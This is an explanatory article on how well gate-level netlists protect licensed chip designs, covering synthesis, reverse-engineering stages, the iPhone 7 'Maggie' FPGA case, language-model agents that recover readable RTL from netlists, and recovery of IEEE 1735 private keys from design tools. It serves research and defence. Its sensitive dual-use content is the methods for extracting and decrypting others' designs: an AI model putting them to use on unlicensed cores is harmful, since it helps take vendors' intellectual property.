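# Netlists and model weights: how far the form of a design protects it from being copied or understood

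## What a netlist is and what it leaves out

A digital chip consists of logic gates, small circuits that each compute something like AND or NOT on signals that are either 0 or 1. Few companies design every part of a chip themselves. Since the 1990s, they have commonly licensed finished blocks, such as a processor or a USB controller, from specialist vendors and combined them with their own designs. These blocks are called IP (intellectual property) cores. The vendor has to give the buyer a design complete enough to manufacture, and the buyer could also use that design in chips it hasn't paid for.

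Contracts deal with part of this problem, and the form in which the design is delivered deals with another part. A vendor can deliver a gate-level netlist instead of the source code its engineers wrote. The netlist lists the logic gates and storage cells and the wires that connect them, but leaves out the designer's structure and explanations. The buyer can build chips from it but cannot easily read it.

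Owners of neural networks have a similar worry. A network's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine what it computes, and a customer who runs the network on its own machines has those numbers. Whether rewriting the weights could protect a model as a netlist protects a circuit depends on how much protection a netlist gives, which is less than people often suppose in one respect and more in another.

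### From source code to gates to shapes

Engineers describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. RTL looks much like ordinary program code, with named signals, comments, nested modules, and arithmetic on whole numbers. It is built around registers, which are rows of one-bit storage cells (flip-flops). Each register holds a number and takes a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. The engineer states how that new value follows from the registers' current values and the circuit's inputs. The engineer can also make the width of a number or the depth of a buffer a parameter, so changing one line produces a different circuit.

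Logic synthesis breaks all of this down by automatically translating RTL into gates. YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of the manual for the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, follows one small design through the stages. The tool first represents the code with coarse blocks such as adders and registers, then replaces each block with generic gates. Libre-Chip's hosted copy of the manual lists five built-in kinds: NOT, AND, OR, XOR and the multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two inputs. Finally, the tool replaces the generic gates with cells from a library, the set of gates available in a particular manufacturing process, each with a known size.

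Synthesis makes a design more concrete. A plus sign in RTL could become any of several adder circuits, and the netlist fixes which one, along with the area and roughly the speed. Synthesis also loses information. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents can work out what an unfamiliar circuit does, lists the losses as names, hierarchy (the division into modules), word-level structure (the fact that a particular 32 wires carry one number) and generator parameters. Comments are also lost, as soon as the tool reads the file.

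Synthesis tools can keep many of a design's signal names and module boundaries, which help engineers debug their own chips. The unmodified netlist that Zhou and colleagues gave their agents still grouped some wires into multi-bit words, which a later processing step split up. A vendor who wants an opaque netlist therefore has to remove this information deliberately.

After synthesis, placement and routing software gives every cell a position and draws the wires between cells in stacked layers of metal. The result is the layout, the geometric shapes from which a factory makes the chip in one particular process. The layout adds all the physical detail, including the actual distances and therefore the actual delays. It doesn't list the connections explicitly, so the fact that gate A feeds gate B has to be inferred from which shapes touch.

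Tracing the shapes in a layout back to connections is mechanical work. Zhou and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-6.1-sol the specification of a small circuit of about 2,000 cells and asked it to find eight planted defects. It succeeded in 3 of 5 valid runs from the netlist and in 2 of 4 from a layout without names. The median number of steps rose from 49 with the netlist to 62.5 with the layout. The pass rates mean little with so few runs. The modest increase in steps is more informative, because the agent wrote its own extraction software unprompted and then continued as if it had received a netlist. Most of the information that would make a finished design easier to read is therefore lost in synthesis, not in layout.

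Every step must preserve the circuit's function. Manufacturing a chip that differs even subtly from its source code could waste a lot of money, so engineers use formal equivalence checking, which proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs on every clock cycle for every valid sequence of inputs. The software usually pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. It then searches for any combination of inputs and stored values that would give paired registers different next values or make the circuits' outputs differ. Proving that no such combination exists proves that the circuits agree. Synthesis therefore changes how the circuit is written without changing its outputs, so a netlist can omit the designer's reasons but still contains all of the circuit's behaviour.

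### A counter that adds one

The design in the YosysHQ manual is a two-bit counter. The line that does the counting is `count <= count + 2'd1`, where `2'd1` is the number 1 written in two bits. At each tick, this line adds one to the register `count`. The design also has a reset and an enable input.

Call the low bit q0 and the high bit q1. The counter runs through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The low bit flips at every tick, and the high bit flips exactly when the low bit is 1. XOR is the gate whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, so the whole counter comes down to this:

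    next q0 = NOT q0
    next q1 = q1 XOR q0

Two flip-flops to store the bits complete the netlist. It contains no plus sign, no number 1 and no count. Because there are only two bits, a reader who knows binary arithmetic will still guess what the circuit is for.

Now restore the reset and the enable:

    next q0 = (NOT rst) AND (q0 XOR en)
    next q1 = (NOT rst) AND (q1 XOR (q0 AND en))

The gates that do the adding are already hard to point to, because the enable signal has moved into the middle of them. The manual's example library makes them harder to find because it has no XOR, only buffers, inverters, NAND, NOR and a flip-flop. In the plain counter, q1 XOR q0 can become four NAND gates, or three NANDs and one new inverter if the circuit reuses the inverter that already computes NOT q0. At the library's sizes (4 units for a NAND, 3 for an inverter), the first version takes 16 units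 and the second 15, so software that minimises area would choose the second to save one unit. Both bits would then share an inverter, which a person drawing the circuit by hand might never have done.

Widening the counter finishes the job. In general a bit flips when every bit below it is 1:

    next qk = qk XOR (q0 AND q1 AND ... AND q(k-1))

For 32 bits, only the numbers in the RTL change. The simplest gate version needs 32 flip-flops, 31 XORs, a chain of 30 ANDs and an inverter, and building the XORs and ANDs from NANDs and inverters brings the total to a couple of hundred cells. Someone who knew what to look for could spot the chain. But a signal passing through 30 gates in one tick slows the chip, so a synthesis tool under a speed target will rebuild the chain as a shallower tree, share pieces of it, and merge it with neighbouring logic that uses the same signals.

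The netlist also doesn't have to record that those 32 flip-flops belong together, or which of them holds the lowest bit. Even the direction of counting depends partly on how the bits are read. If you read every stored 0 as a 1 and every stored 1 as a 0, the same gates count down instead of up. The gates "add one" only under a particular convention for reading them, and that convention was in the source code.

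A netlist leaves out more than assembly code, the instruction-by-instruction listing of a compiled program to which people often compare it. A compiled program that increments a 32-bit number still contains an instruction that adds to a 32-bit number. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a software binary keeps the meaning of its instructions, whereas synthesis erases the word-level operators altogether. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, repeats the field's phrase for what remains, a "sea of gates", and describes reverse engineering as putting back the abstractions that design took out.

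### The forms in which vendors sell a design

Vendors classify cores as soft, firm or hard, but they don't fully agree on what the terms mean. In the University of Florida lecture slides *Watermarking of HW IPs/ Secure IP*, Tehranipoor uses soft for source code, firm for a design whose parts already have positions, and hard for a finished layout. The vendor CAST (2004) offered "soft cores (HDL source)" for ASICs, which are chips manufactured for one purpose, and "firm cores (optimized netlists)" for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Other writers call a netlist soft too, because the buyer still has to place and route it. A buyer who sees "soft core" on a data sheet should therefore ask whether it includes source code.

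The forms differ in how easily a buyer can take them to another factory.

| Form | Usual trade name | Moving it to a different process |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Soft | Run synthesis again with the new library |
| Netlist of generic gates | Soft or firm | Map the gates to the new library |
| Netlist of one library's cells | Firm | Replace each cell by its function, then map again |
| Layout | Hard | Redo the physical design |

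A generic gate is only a Boolean function, such as AND, which is the same at every foundry. The last stage of synthesis chooses physical cells to implement the gates, and it doesn't use the RTL. A vendor can therefore sell a netlist of generic gates to customers of any foundry without showing them the RTL.

A netlist of standard cells is different because it refers to the cells of one library. Remapping it to another library is still routine, since the library file gives each cell's function, such as `(A*B)'` for the NAND gate in the YosysHQ example. The buyer loses some tuning, because the tool picked the original gates to suit the old process's sizes and delays. FPGA netlists are similarly tied to a device maker. Gaisler's *Download GRLIB*, for example, lists netlists of a floating-point unit for Xilinx and Altera devices, under a separate evaluation licence. TechTarget's *IP core intellectual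 property core* likewise describes firm cores as less portable than soft ones.

A layout follows the design rules of one foundry's process, which set the minimum widths and spacings that its machines can reliably produce, so another foundry cannot simply manufacture the same shapes. This gives some protection in practice, but the protection is limited because someone who extracts the netlist from the layout is then in the situation described in the third row of the table.

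### Copying, understanding, changing and imitating

Whether any of this protects the vendor depends on what the other party wants to do. Tehranipoor's slides list several threats: cloning (using a core without a licence), overuse (using it more than the contract allows), modifying a core and reselling it as new, overproduction by the foundry, and reverse engineering. They do not count making a compatible core as cloning. For judging a netlist, these cases reduce to four aims: copying the design, understanding it, changing it, or imitating its behaviour with a different design.

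The netlist form does nothing to prevent copying. The buyer received the file in order to put it into a chip, and putting it into a second chip takes the same steps. HWRE-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, had to deal with this problem in testing whether agents understand circuits. The obvious exercise is to ask for RTL equivalent to a given chip. But a correct netlist is already an exact model of the circuit at every clock tick, so an agent could wrap the netlist in a new file, hand it in and get full marks from an equivalence checker. HWRE-Bench therefore requires every task to include a control in which a copied netlist must score zero. Outside the benchmark, protection against unlicensed chips has to come from the law, or from a lock or encryption that the vendor adds to the netlist.

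The missing names and words make a netlist harder to understand. A competitor who wants to learn how a vendor made its multiplier so small, or an auditor who wants to know whether a block contains a hidden function, has to work out from the netlist what the RTL would have shown directly.

Small local repairs to a netlist are feasible, but changes that the designer would have made by editing a parameter are harder. In HWRE-Bench, agents running DeepSeek-flash received a defective netlist, the specification and a tool for replaying test cases, and on average fixed at least 7.5 of the 8 planted defects. To turn the 32-bit counter into a 40-bit one, an engineer with the RTL edits the width, while an engineer with only the netlist has to find the counter, work out which flip-flop holds the top bit, and extend logic that the synthesis tool has rearranged and shared with neighbouring circuits.

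*Designing Around an Encrypted Netlist*, a position paper in Design & Reuse by Scott Barrick of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, argues for buying source and lists the practical problems of working without it. A buyer who wants a deeper buffer or another USB endpoint has to go back to the vendor for a new file, possibly for a fee. A company that has licensed a PCI-Express controller cannot take out the standard encoder inside it and use it elsewhere in the same chip. Its engineers also cannot narrow down the location of a fault. Some of these problems come from the encryption, which prevents the buyer from looking at the design at all, and would be milder with a plain netlist. Slower simulation, however, seems to come from the gates themselves. Mentor's test suite for a USB controller took 18 hours with RTL and about 63 hours with the encrypted netlist, which the paper attributes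 to simulators being unable to optimise netlists.

Someone trying to imitate a design may have black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and see outputs, or white-box access, which gives them the circuit itself (or, for a model, the weights). This distinction matters even more for neural networks than for circuits. Someone building a compatible part can often work from the published documentation and black-box access, so hiding the source barely slows them down.

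A netlist gives an imitator more than a sealed chip would. Someone with the netlist can simulate the circuit, which provides everything black-box access does, and can also inspect its structure. Suppose a chip contains a 32-bit counter whose only visible effect is a warning signal when it overflows. From outside, a tester must wait about 4.3 billion ticks to see the warning once, and anyone who gives up after a million cannot tell that counter from a 40-bit one. Someone with the netlist can count the counter's flip-flops, once they have found them. Zhou and colleagues made their tasks difficult through details like this, including counter widths, settings where zero means the maximum, and numbers that stay at their limit instead of wrapping round. They also ran a black-box task, in which the agent had a specification and a compiled simulation model with eight bugs. The agent passed 5 of 14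 valid runs. That task used a different circuit, so the result doesn't measure how much a netlist would have helped, but it does show that an investigator can make some progress from outputs alone.

### Is the protection "reasonable"?

Introductions to the subject commonly state that a netlist gives the vendor "reasonable protection" against reverse engineering. Strictly, this claim covers understanding the design and perhaps changing it, but not copying it. It would be false as a claim about piracy in general.

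Vendors' behaviour is a better guide than the phrase, and Arm is the clearest case. In October 2015 the company released a free evaluation version of its small Cortex-M0 processor, and ARM (2015) described the package as a "pre-configured Verilog netlist". *An introduction to ARM Cortex-M0 DesignStart*, an Arm white paper (Burr and Menasvet, 2017), describes the free version as "obfuscated, flattened, gate-level Verilog" and the licensed one as "documented, unobfuscated Verilog". Licensees can choose up to 32 interrupt lines and a fast or a small multiplier, while the free version has 32 lines and the fast multiplier. Arm still offers the Cortex-M0, and now the larger Cortex-M3, for evaluation on similar terms, with a fixed configuration and obfuscated code.

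Arm's free processor was a complete, working implementation of the architecture in a form that synthesis tools accept. The user agreement limited it to design and prototyping, and manufacture required a separate licence, which suggests that Arm did not rely on the gate-level form to prevent copying. That form did keep users from reading and reconfiguring the processor. Arm also left some features out of the free version, including low-power support. This protects those features better than any obfuscation could, because analysis cannot recover a feature that is not in the file.

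Other vendors make the same distinction. Actel (2010), a maker of FPGAs, included obfuscated cores that customers could use but not modify in the free edition of its design software, and RTL source for a broad selection of cores in the $2,495 edition. For the successor product, Microchip's *Licensing* lists an RTL source licence that permits editing and an obfuscated licence that does not. Microchip does not support edited code, even under the RTL source licence. Its obfuscated code is not necessarily a netlist, but the customer still gives up the right to edit the design.

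The Design & Reuse paper gives an example in which a disk controller costs $9,000 as an encrypted core with a one-year licence and $32,000 as source. Three years of the encrypted version cost $27,000, and a fourth makes it more expensive than the source. The paper describes these amounts as illustrative, and its writer worked for a company that had source code to sell. The higher price also buys freedom from the time limit, just as Actel's more expensive edition also supported larger chips, so neither price difference isolates the value of being able to read the design. Both suggest that vendors treat source as a distinct and more expensive product, which would make little sense if customers could cheaply turn the protected form back into source.

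That last condition is the weak point, because what counts as "reasonable" depends on how much effort the analysis takes, which changes over time. In March 2026, Karadağ and colleagues still described manual analysis of netlists as highly time-consuming and full automation as elusive. In November, Zhou and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5, given only the layout of a small circuit for softmax (a calculation that turns a list of scores into proportions), took less than ten minutes to write RTL that matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Matching outputs doesn't prove understanding, as the copied netlist shows, but the agent also identified the main parts of the calculation. The circuit had about 1,900 gates, while modern chips have anything from hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors. At least for a block that small, a netlist probably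 does very little to keep a vendor's methods private.

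## Recovering a readable design from a netlist

The figure of ten minutes for a circuit of 1,900 gates is very recent. A few years ago, a team of specialists needed months to work out what a circuit of about 5,000 gates did. Much of the difference is due to language models, which build on two decades of research into the regularities that synthesis leaves in a netlist, and on formal tools that can check whether a plausible answer is correct.

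### Getting a netlist without buying one

Several parties routinely have a netlist or something close to it. The customer who licensed a core has one, and the foundry receives the layout, from which it can trace the connections. Baehr, Hepp and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Hardware Design and Hardware Reverse Engineering*, argue that an attacker with a foundry's help would have the resources to analyse any chip. Starting from a finished chip takes so much work that it is usually worthwhile only when the stakes are high, as they can be for a state.

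Starting from a finished chip also means destroying it. A laboratory removes the package, takes off the layers one at a time, and photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles with an electron microscope. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers, and recognises the wires and standard cells. Following the wires from cell to cell then gives the netlist. The preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, according to Karadağ and colleagues. Analysing the images is cheaper and needs only ordinary computers, according to *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a Chaos Computer Club talk on checking chips for hidden changes.

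The pictures are never perfect. A speck of dust can hide a wire, and uneven removal can take away part of a layer, so an error-free netlist requires several copies of the same chip. Academic laboratories also lag behind chip manufacturers. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that disclosed the generation of chip studied. Most covered processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, only four covered the type of transistor that arrived around 2012, and none covered its successor from around 2022. This offers some reassurance to makers of the newest chips, although a laboratory that could analyze those chips might have little reason to publish.

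Designs are much cheaper to extract from FPGAs. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the product has to store a configuration file, called a bitstream, in a separate memory and load it at every start. The file's format is usually secret, but every customer needs the vendor's software for producing bitstreams, so researchers can run it on designs they already know and compare the results. Volunteers have documented some device families this way. Many FPGAs encrypt the bitstream, but researchers have repeatedly broken the encryption, and cheap devices often have none. Claims of complete success need some care, since Karadağ and colleagues list one paper that reported perfect recovery of a format after a test on a three-bit adder.

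A netlist is only about halfway to a readable design. In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) divide reverse engineering into a physical part, which ends with the netlist, and a functional part, which begins there. They interviewed 21 specialists, including themselves, to build a severity score for attacks. One component of the score reflects how far the attacker has to get. An attack that needs only an opened package receives 0.91 out of 1, one that needs a netlist 0.34, and one that needs the complete function 0.07. The specialists evidently regarded the functional part as a serious obstacle in itself.

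On the full scale of 0 to 10, stealing the design of a multiplier scores 2.17, while reading secret keys out of an unprotected memory, which takes only microscope images, scores 7.36. The score for theft is low more because of how CRESS counts harm than because theft is difficult. The users of a device may lose nothing when a competitor learns how its multiplier works, though Hepp and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may lose a lot. Their ratings date from December 2023, before the language-model results described below.

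### The four stages of analysis

Karadağ and colleagues divide the functional part into partitioning, module identification, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking. Synthesis cannot remove all the regularities in the design, because many are part of what the circuit does.

Partitioning groups gates that belonged together in the RTL. Engineers build wide structures by repeating narrow ones, so the flip-flops of a 32-bit register usually take new values under the same control signal, receive data from the same neighbouring registers, and have similar gates in front of them. Software can look for these similarities without knowing what the register holds. To find whole modules, it relies on modules having more wires within them than between them. In control logic, by contrast, the flip-flops that track which step the circuit has reached (its state machine) tend to each have different logic in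 front of them, and their outputs tend to reach many parts of the circuit.

Module identification works out what each group does. Engineers draw on a limited stock of parts, such as adders, comparators and counters, so software can compare an unknown group with a library of them. Comparing the wiring is fragile because synthesis rearranges it. Software can instead compare the function, which synthesis has to preserve. The function also reveals the order of the bits. In the 32-bit counter, the lowest bit affects the next value of all 32 bits, while the highest affects only itself. A solver can then prove or refute a guess such as "this group adds two numbers".

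Publicly available parts make this stage much easier. Baehr and colleagues note that an analyst who suspects an open-source processor can put the whole processor into the library and be sure of a match. The unmatched remainder is the vendor's own work, the part most worth stealing. A company that surrounds its secret block with free ones therefore makes the secret block easier to find.

After the second stage, the analyst has a list of parts and connections but does not know the order in which they act. Algorithmic recovery combines the control logic with the parts it controls to give a sequence of calculations. A circuit with 1,000 flip-flops has 2 to the power of 1,000 conceivable states, too many to examine, but it visits only a tiny fraction of them in normal use. Analysts can reconstruct every step of a small state machine, or simulate the circuit with realistic inputs and observe which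 calculations occur.

Sensemaking means finding out what the algorithm is for. It depends on knowing the conventions of the chip's field. For example, an engineer who has designed many audio filters will recognise another one. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found no automated method for this stage, only experts reading the recovered algorithm.

The regularities have exceptions, which much of the literature has avoided. Almost all the published algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which imaging rarely provides. Some assume that the previous stage worked perfectly. Others have been tested only on netlists that the synthesis tool had not optimised, or on purely arithmetic circuits.

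Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Of the 187 papers in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, 31 had released code or data, and papers with defence funding or industry affiliations did so less often than the rest. Two papers shared an artifact, so there were 30 to test. Research assistants spent at least six hours on an artifact before giving up on it. They obtained 25 of the 30 and ran all 20 of the tools among them, but reproduced the key results of only seven. Most of the failures came from missing inputs, such as the netlists or labelled images the original team had used to test its software. The other methods may still work, but a vendor trying to judge the risk has had few results to rely on.

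### The chip behind a phone's home button

Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, worked through all four stages on a commercial product, Apple's iPhone 7. The phone's home button doesn't move. When the user presses it, a small actuator produces a tap that feels like a click. The phone also contains an FPGA that Apple's firmware calls Maggie, and many people had speculated about its purpose. Leaked circuit diagrams and Apple's patents suggested that Maggie controlled the actuator but didn't show how.

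Getting the netlist was the easy part because the bitstream comes with the phone's publicly available firmware, and this type of FPGA has no encryption feature that Apple could have used. Converting the bitstream produced a netlist of 5,046 gates, including 1,342 flip-flops. The team later repaired by hand 36 wires that the conversion had left with a missing end.

The first two stages went fairly well. After some tidying of the netlist, the team used software and manual work to assign 83% of the gates to structures such as registers, arithmetic and communication interfaces. They also found the order of the bits in 71% of the groups where it mattered. However, they could not fully separate the state machines, even by hand. Published methods look for state machines as small closed loops, in which each state determines the next, but in Maggie a single loop contained more than 5,000 gates.

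The team got round the problem by recording the signals that entered and left the FPGA in a working phone and replaying them in a simulation of the netlist. The simulation showed which path the data took at each clock tick, so the team could follow the calculation without knowing why the control logic had selected that path. Four units that multiply and add did almost all the arithmetic, each repeating its own sequence of operations. The team wrote a Python program from these sequences and checked it against the recorded outputs.

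The team now had a working copy of the algorithm but lacked the expertise to interpret it. They gave the program to a signal-processing expert, who didn't need to know anything about the netlist. The analysis revealed details that copying the bitstream would not have: a series of filters, their exact coefficients, and a control loop that compares the actuator's movement with the intended movement and corrects the difference.

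The work took months, mainly because the team had to write its own tools, which it would not have to do again. With improved versions of those tools, the team extracted the Python program from Maggie again in days, whereas extracting it manually had taken weeks. A second signal-processing design, with about 1,000 gates and public source, then took only a few days. Without knowing what this second design was, an expert drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one.

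The tools worked less well on processors. Across the test designs, the software could prove that between 1% and 91% of non-storage gates were arithmetic, with processors towards the low end. Klix and colleagues suggest that signal processing has more structure to find. Their success on Maggie also depended on recording signals from a working phone. The buyer of a core can simulate it with its documented inputs, but a foundry with only a layout may not be able to.

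### Language models with a proof checker

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) tests how well language models can write RTL from a netlist without an analyst's help. Its method, LOCA, appeared in November 2026. It assumes that the attacker knows what each type of gate does and has a netlist stripped of all names, even those of the inputs and outputs. The attacker has no RTL, specification, test cases or working chip. A paying customer would be in an easier position, with at least a data sheet.

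An answer counted as a recovery only if it met two conditions. The first was formal equivalence with the netlist after one reset, which a tool had to prove. Since a copied netlist would pass, as in HWRE-Bench, the second condition measured how much of the gate-level detail had gone:

    R = 1 − N(answer) / N(netlist)

Here N is the number of Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) in the text. A copied netlist scores 0%. The simplest gate version of the plain 32-bit counter has 62 of these operators and `count + 1` has none, so recovering `count + 1` would score 100%. Efe and colleagues required a score above 60%.

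R has an obvious loophole, because a long table of stored outputs contains no Boolean operators and so would score well. The models were not given R, so they could not optimize for it. The researchers also found that tables and similar constructs in the proven answers amounted to at most 9% of the netlist's gates. When they counted every kind of operator instead, LOCA recovered as many cases as before.

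LOCA partitions the netlist by using its regularities to group flip-flops that probably form one register. It then gives a language model all the logic that determines the register's next value. A designer probably wrote that logic in a few lines, which the model tries to recover. A checker tests each rewritten piece and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. If the model keeps failing, LOCA leaves the original gates in place, so the result is less readable but still correct.

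The choice of cuts mattered more than the size of the pieces. Efe and colleagues tried two standard ways of clustering a network, checked every piece the same way, and recovered nothing in 12 runs. On one design, they kept each flip-flop's logic whole but did not group the flip-flops into registers, and R stayed between 33% and 49%.

The main comparison was between LOCA and putting the whole netlist into a prompt and asking for RTL. It covered 21 pairings of a model with a circuit, and the models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. The researchers also tested five circuits that they had not used while developing the method.

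| Test | LOCA | Whole netlist in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model and circuit pairs recovered at least once | 17 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Successful attempts on those pairs | 88 of 119 | 7 of 152 |
| Fresh circuits, Haiku 5.5 | 20 of 25 | 20 of 50 |
| Fresh circuits, Sonnet 5.5 | 13 of 15 | 36 of 50 |
| Fresh circuits, GPT-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 | 34 of 50 |

With Haiku, a low-cost model, the median run cost between 4 and 71 cents, depending on the circuit. LOCA calls the model many times, so comparing it with a single prompt is not entirely fair. Efe and colleagues therefore gave a Haiku agent the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to the cost of a typical LOCA run. The agent succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions, while LOCA succeeded in 62 of 70 runs on the same seven circuits.

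LOCA looks less impressive on the fresh circuits, which had between 520 and 656 gates. Sonnet and GPT recovered them from a plain prompt about 70% of the time. LOCA still did better, but these results are arguably worse news for vendors, who can no longer assume that an attacker needs expertise in reverse engineering to recover a small circuit.

Size does not reliably predict difficulty, either. Both Claude models failed in all 13 of their LOCA runs on a controller of only 111 gates, because duplicated logic remained after the final clean-up, yet GPT recovered it three times out of three. Sonnet also failed three times on a 3,375-gate circuit for DES, an old encryption standard.

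### Whether the recovered code is useful

Someone who steals a design usually wants to change it or learn from it, and a high R doesn't guarantee that the recovered code helps with either. Efe and colleagues asked Haiku to make the same small change to two circuits, starting from either recovered RTL or the netlist. An attempt succeeded only if the edited design was formally equivalent to the designer's RTL with the same change. Haiku succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with the recovered RTL and 7 of 10 with the netlist.

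This is weak evidence that recovery makes editing easier. If the three failures had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, there would have been about a one in ten chance of all three being on the netlist. The 7 successes on the netlist are consistent with the small repairs that agents made in HWRE-Bench. Neither experiment tested a large change, such as adding a feature, where readable code would probably help most.

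A second test measured how well Haiku understood 42 proven versions of one small circuit, ranging from the netlist to the designer's RTL, by asking it 19 questions about the circuit's behaviour. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly when R was below 20%, and 82 to 87% once R reached 40%. It scored 79% on the designer's code. The test covered only one circuit and one model, but it suggests that code well below the 60% threshold may be readable enough for an attacker.

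### Remembered designs

Many of the test circuits are public, so a model might recognise one and reproduce its source code from memory. That would be little evidence that it could recover a vendor's private design. Efe and colleagues removed the names, kept the agents off the web and screened their 23,000-plus tool calls, but a model could still recognise a circuit from its training.

They therefore changed a public serial interface in four places, any one of which made the published source wrong. Given the whole netlist, Sonnet had recovered the original in 4 of 5 replies, but it returned gate-level copies of the modified version all five times, so it had very likely recovered the original from memory. GPT recovered both versions from a prompt. Haiku with LOCA recovered the modified version in 3 of 3 runs, which it cannot have done by reciting the published code.

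A similar test on an audio interface gave a different result. Haiku recovered a modified version from the whole netlist in 10 of 10 replies, so it was evidently using the gates. But when the researchers changed how the registers encoded their values, without changing the circuit's behaviour, Haiku's success with the whole netlist fell to 1 of 10. It had apparently been relying on visible repetition in the registers. LOCA recovered every version in all five runs. Two of the five fresh circuits had never been published, and Haiku with LOCA recovered both. These controls make memory an unlikely explanation for LOCA's results, though memory may well have inflated some of the results from plain prompts.

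### Larger circuits made of arithmetic

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports recovering designs from much larger netlists. Its method recovered equivalent high-level RTL for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest, the largest of which has 91,584 gates. The earlier methods WolFEx and Hybrid-DATE did so for 26 and 23 of the circuits.

These circuits have no registers, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs. They have no state machines to untangle and no history to follow. Most are also built around arithmetic, which leaves a strong regularity. RTLREX assumes that an output is a sum of simple terms with unknown coefficients:

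    y = (c0 + c1·t1 + c2·t2 + ...) mod 2^w

Each term t is an input, the square of an input or a product of inputs, and w is the number of bits in the output. Setting all inputs to zero gives c0, and varying the inputs one or two at a time gives the other coefficients. The circuit with 91,584 gates turned out to be a sum of 13 products.

The language model handles cases that don't fit the formula. In one circuit, some outputs treated a sum of 511 as 511 but a sum of 512 as −512. A signed ten-bit number runs from −512 to 511, so the model corrected its RTL to hold the sum in ten bits.

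Proving the answers correct was a problem of its own, because ordinary equivalence checkers struggle with large multipliers. WolFEx could report success if its checker ran out of time without finding a mistake. Tang and colleagues instead translated gates into algebra where necessary. If a and b are single bits, their XOR equals a + b − 2ab and their AND equals ab. A pair of gates that adds two bits produces the XOR as the sum and the AND as the carry, and the carry counts double:

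    (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

Repeating this kind of cancellation through the circuit shows that thousands of gates together perform a multiplication. Tang and colleagues obtained complete proofs for all 30 circuits.

They also tested RTLREX without a netlist. They gave it 100 tables, each listing a circuit's output for every possible input, with at most 16 input bits (65,536 rows). It produced exact RTL for all 100, but only 80 of the answers were high-level, meaning that they expressed the calculation in terms of numbers or meaningful fields. The other 20 were correct but still consisted of bit-by-bit logic, so even someone who has a circuit's complete table may not be able to say what it calculates. The same language model without the specialised tools produced 81 exact answers, 74 of them high-level.

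### How large a circuit these methods can handle

The largest circuit with registers that the final version of LOCA recovered has 4,909 gates. It is a controller for a common serial connection, and LOCA recovered it in one of four runs with Sonnet. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor in one of two runs with GPT, for about $25. Commercial designs are often far larger. The phone's FPGA had about as many gates as the largest circuit the final version recovered, but many of those counted as gates were look-up tables, each of which can replace several of LOCA's two-input gates.

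Some of these limits come from the checking, since a proof about a circuit with registers gets harder as the circuit grows. Others come from LOCA's set-up, which assumes one clock, known reset values and an error-free netlist. A licensed netlist may meet these conditions, but one reconstructed from microscope images often won't. Efe and colleagues did not test a complete commercial chip, and their results don't show that running more agents would be enough to recover one.

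However, a licensed core is usually only one block of a chip, and some blocks are small. The circuits that LOCA recovered include serial interfaces, the low-level part of a USB connection (656 gates), and a very small processor (1,648 gates). A vendor of cores like these should probably assume that a customer can get readable RTL from an ordinary netlist for a few dollars. A large processor's size still gives its vendor some protection, at least until someone can reliably repeat the 80386 result.

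## Encryption, locks and licences added to netlists

Vendors who can no longer count on gates being hard to read need some other protection. Vendors and researchers have tried encrypting the file, building a secret key into the circuit, disguising the gates, and forbidding analysis by contract. These measures keep out different people, and they differ in whether the attacker's copy of the design is complete. Rearranging a circuit only makes more work for an analyst, because the file still contains all of the circuit's behaviour. Withholding part of the design can make some questions impossible to answer from the file, but several of the schemes below did not actually withhold that part.

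### Encrypted files

Vendors who encrypt their cores usually follow IEEE 1735, a set of guidelines that all the major makers of chip-design software support. The guidelines cover both RTL and netlists. They are meant to let the buyer's design tool read the core, so that it can simulate the core and build it into a chip, without letting the buyer read it.

The vendor's software first encrypts the design with a new key, called the session key. It then encrypts a copy of the session key for each design tool that customers might use, with a public key from that tool's maker. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt the result. The delivered file contains the encrypted design, the encrypted copies of the session key, and rules about what each tool may show its user. When the buyer opens the file, the tool uses its private key to recover the session key,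 then decrypts the design with it.

The private key therefore has to be on the buyer's computer. The 2014 edition of IEEE 1735 suggested that tool makers could build the key into their software, and recommended using one key for all copies of a product. Anyone who finds the key in one copy can open every core encrypted for that tool. Most cores also support several tools, so their security depends on whichever tool maker protects its key least well.

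In *How Not to Protect Your IP*, Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021) examined six leading tools and recovered every private key in them. They also studied a seventh tool but withheld the results.

| Design tool | Approximate time | Private keys recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Xilinx Vivado | 2 weeks | 5 |
| Microsemi Libero SoC | 1 week | 1 |
| Siemens ModelSim | 3 days | 3 |
| Lattice Radiant | 3 hours | 1 |
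| Cadence Xcelium | 1 hour | 2 |
| Intel Quartus Prime | 1 hour | 1 |

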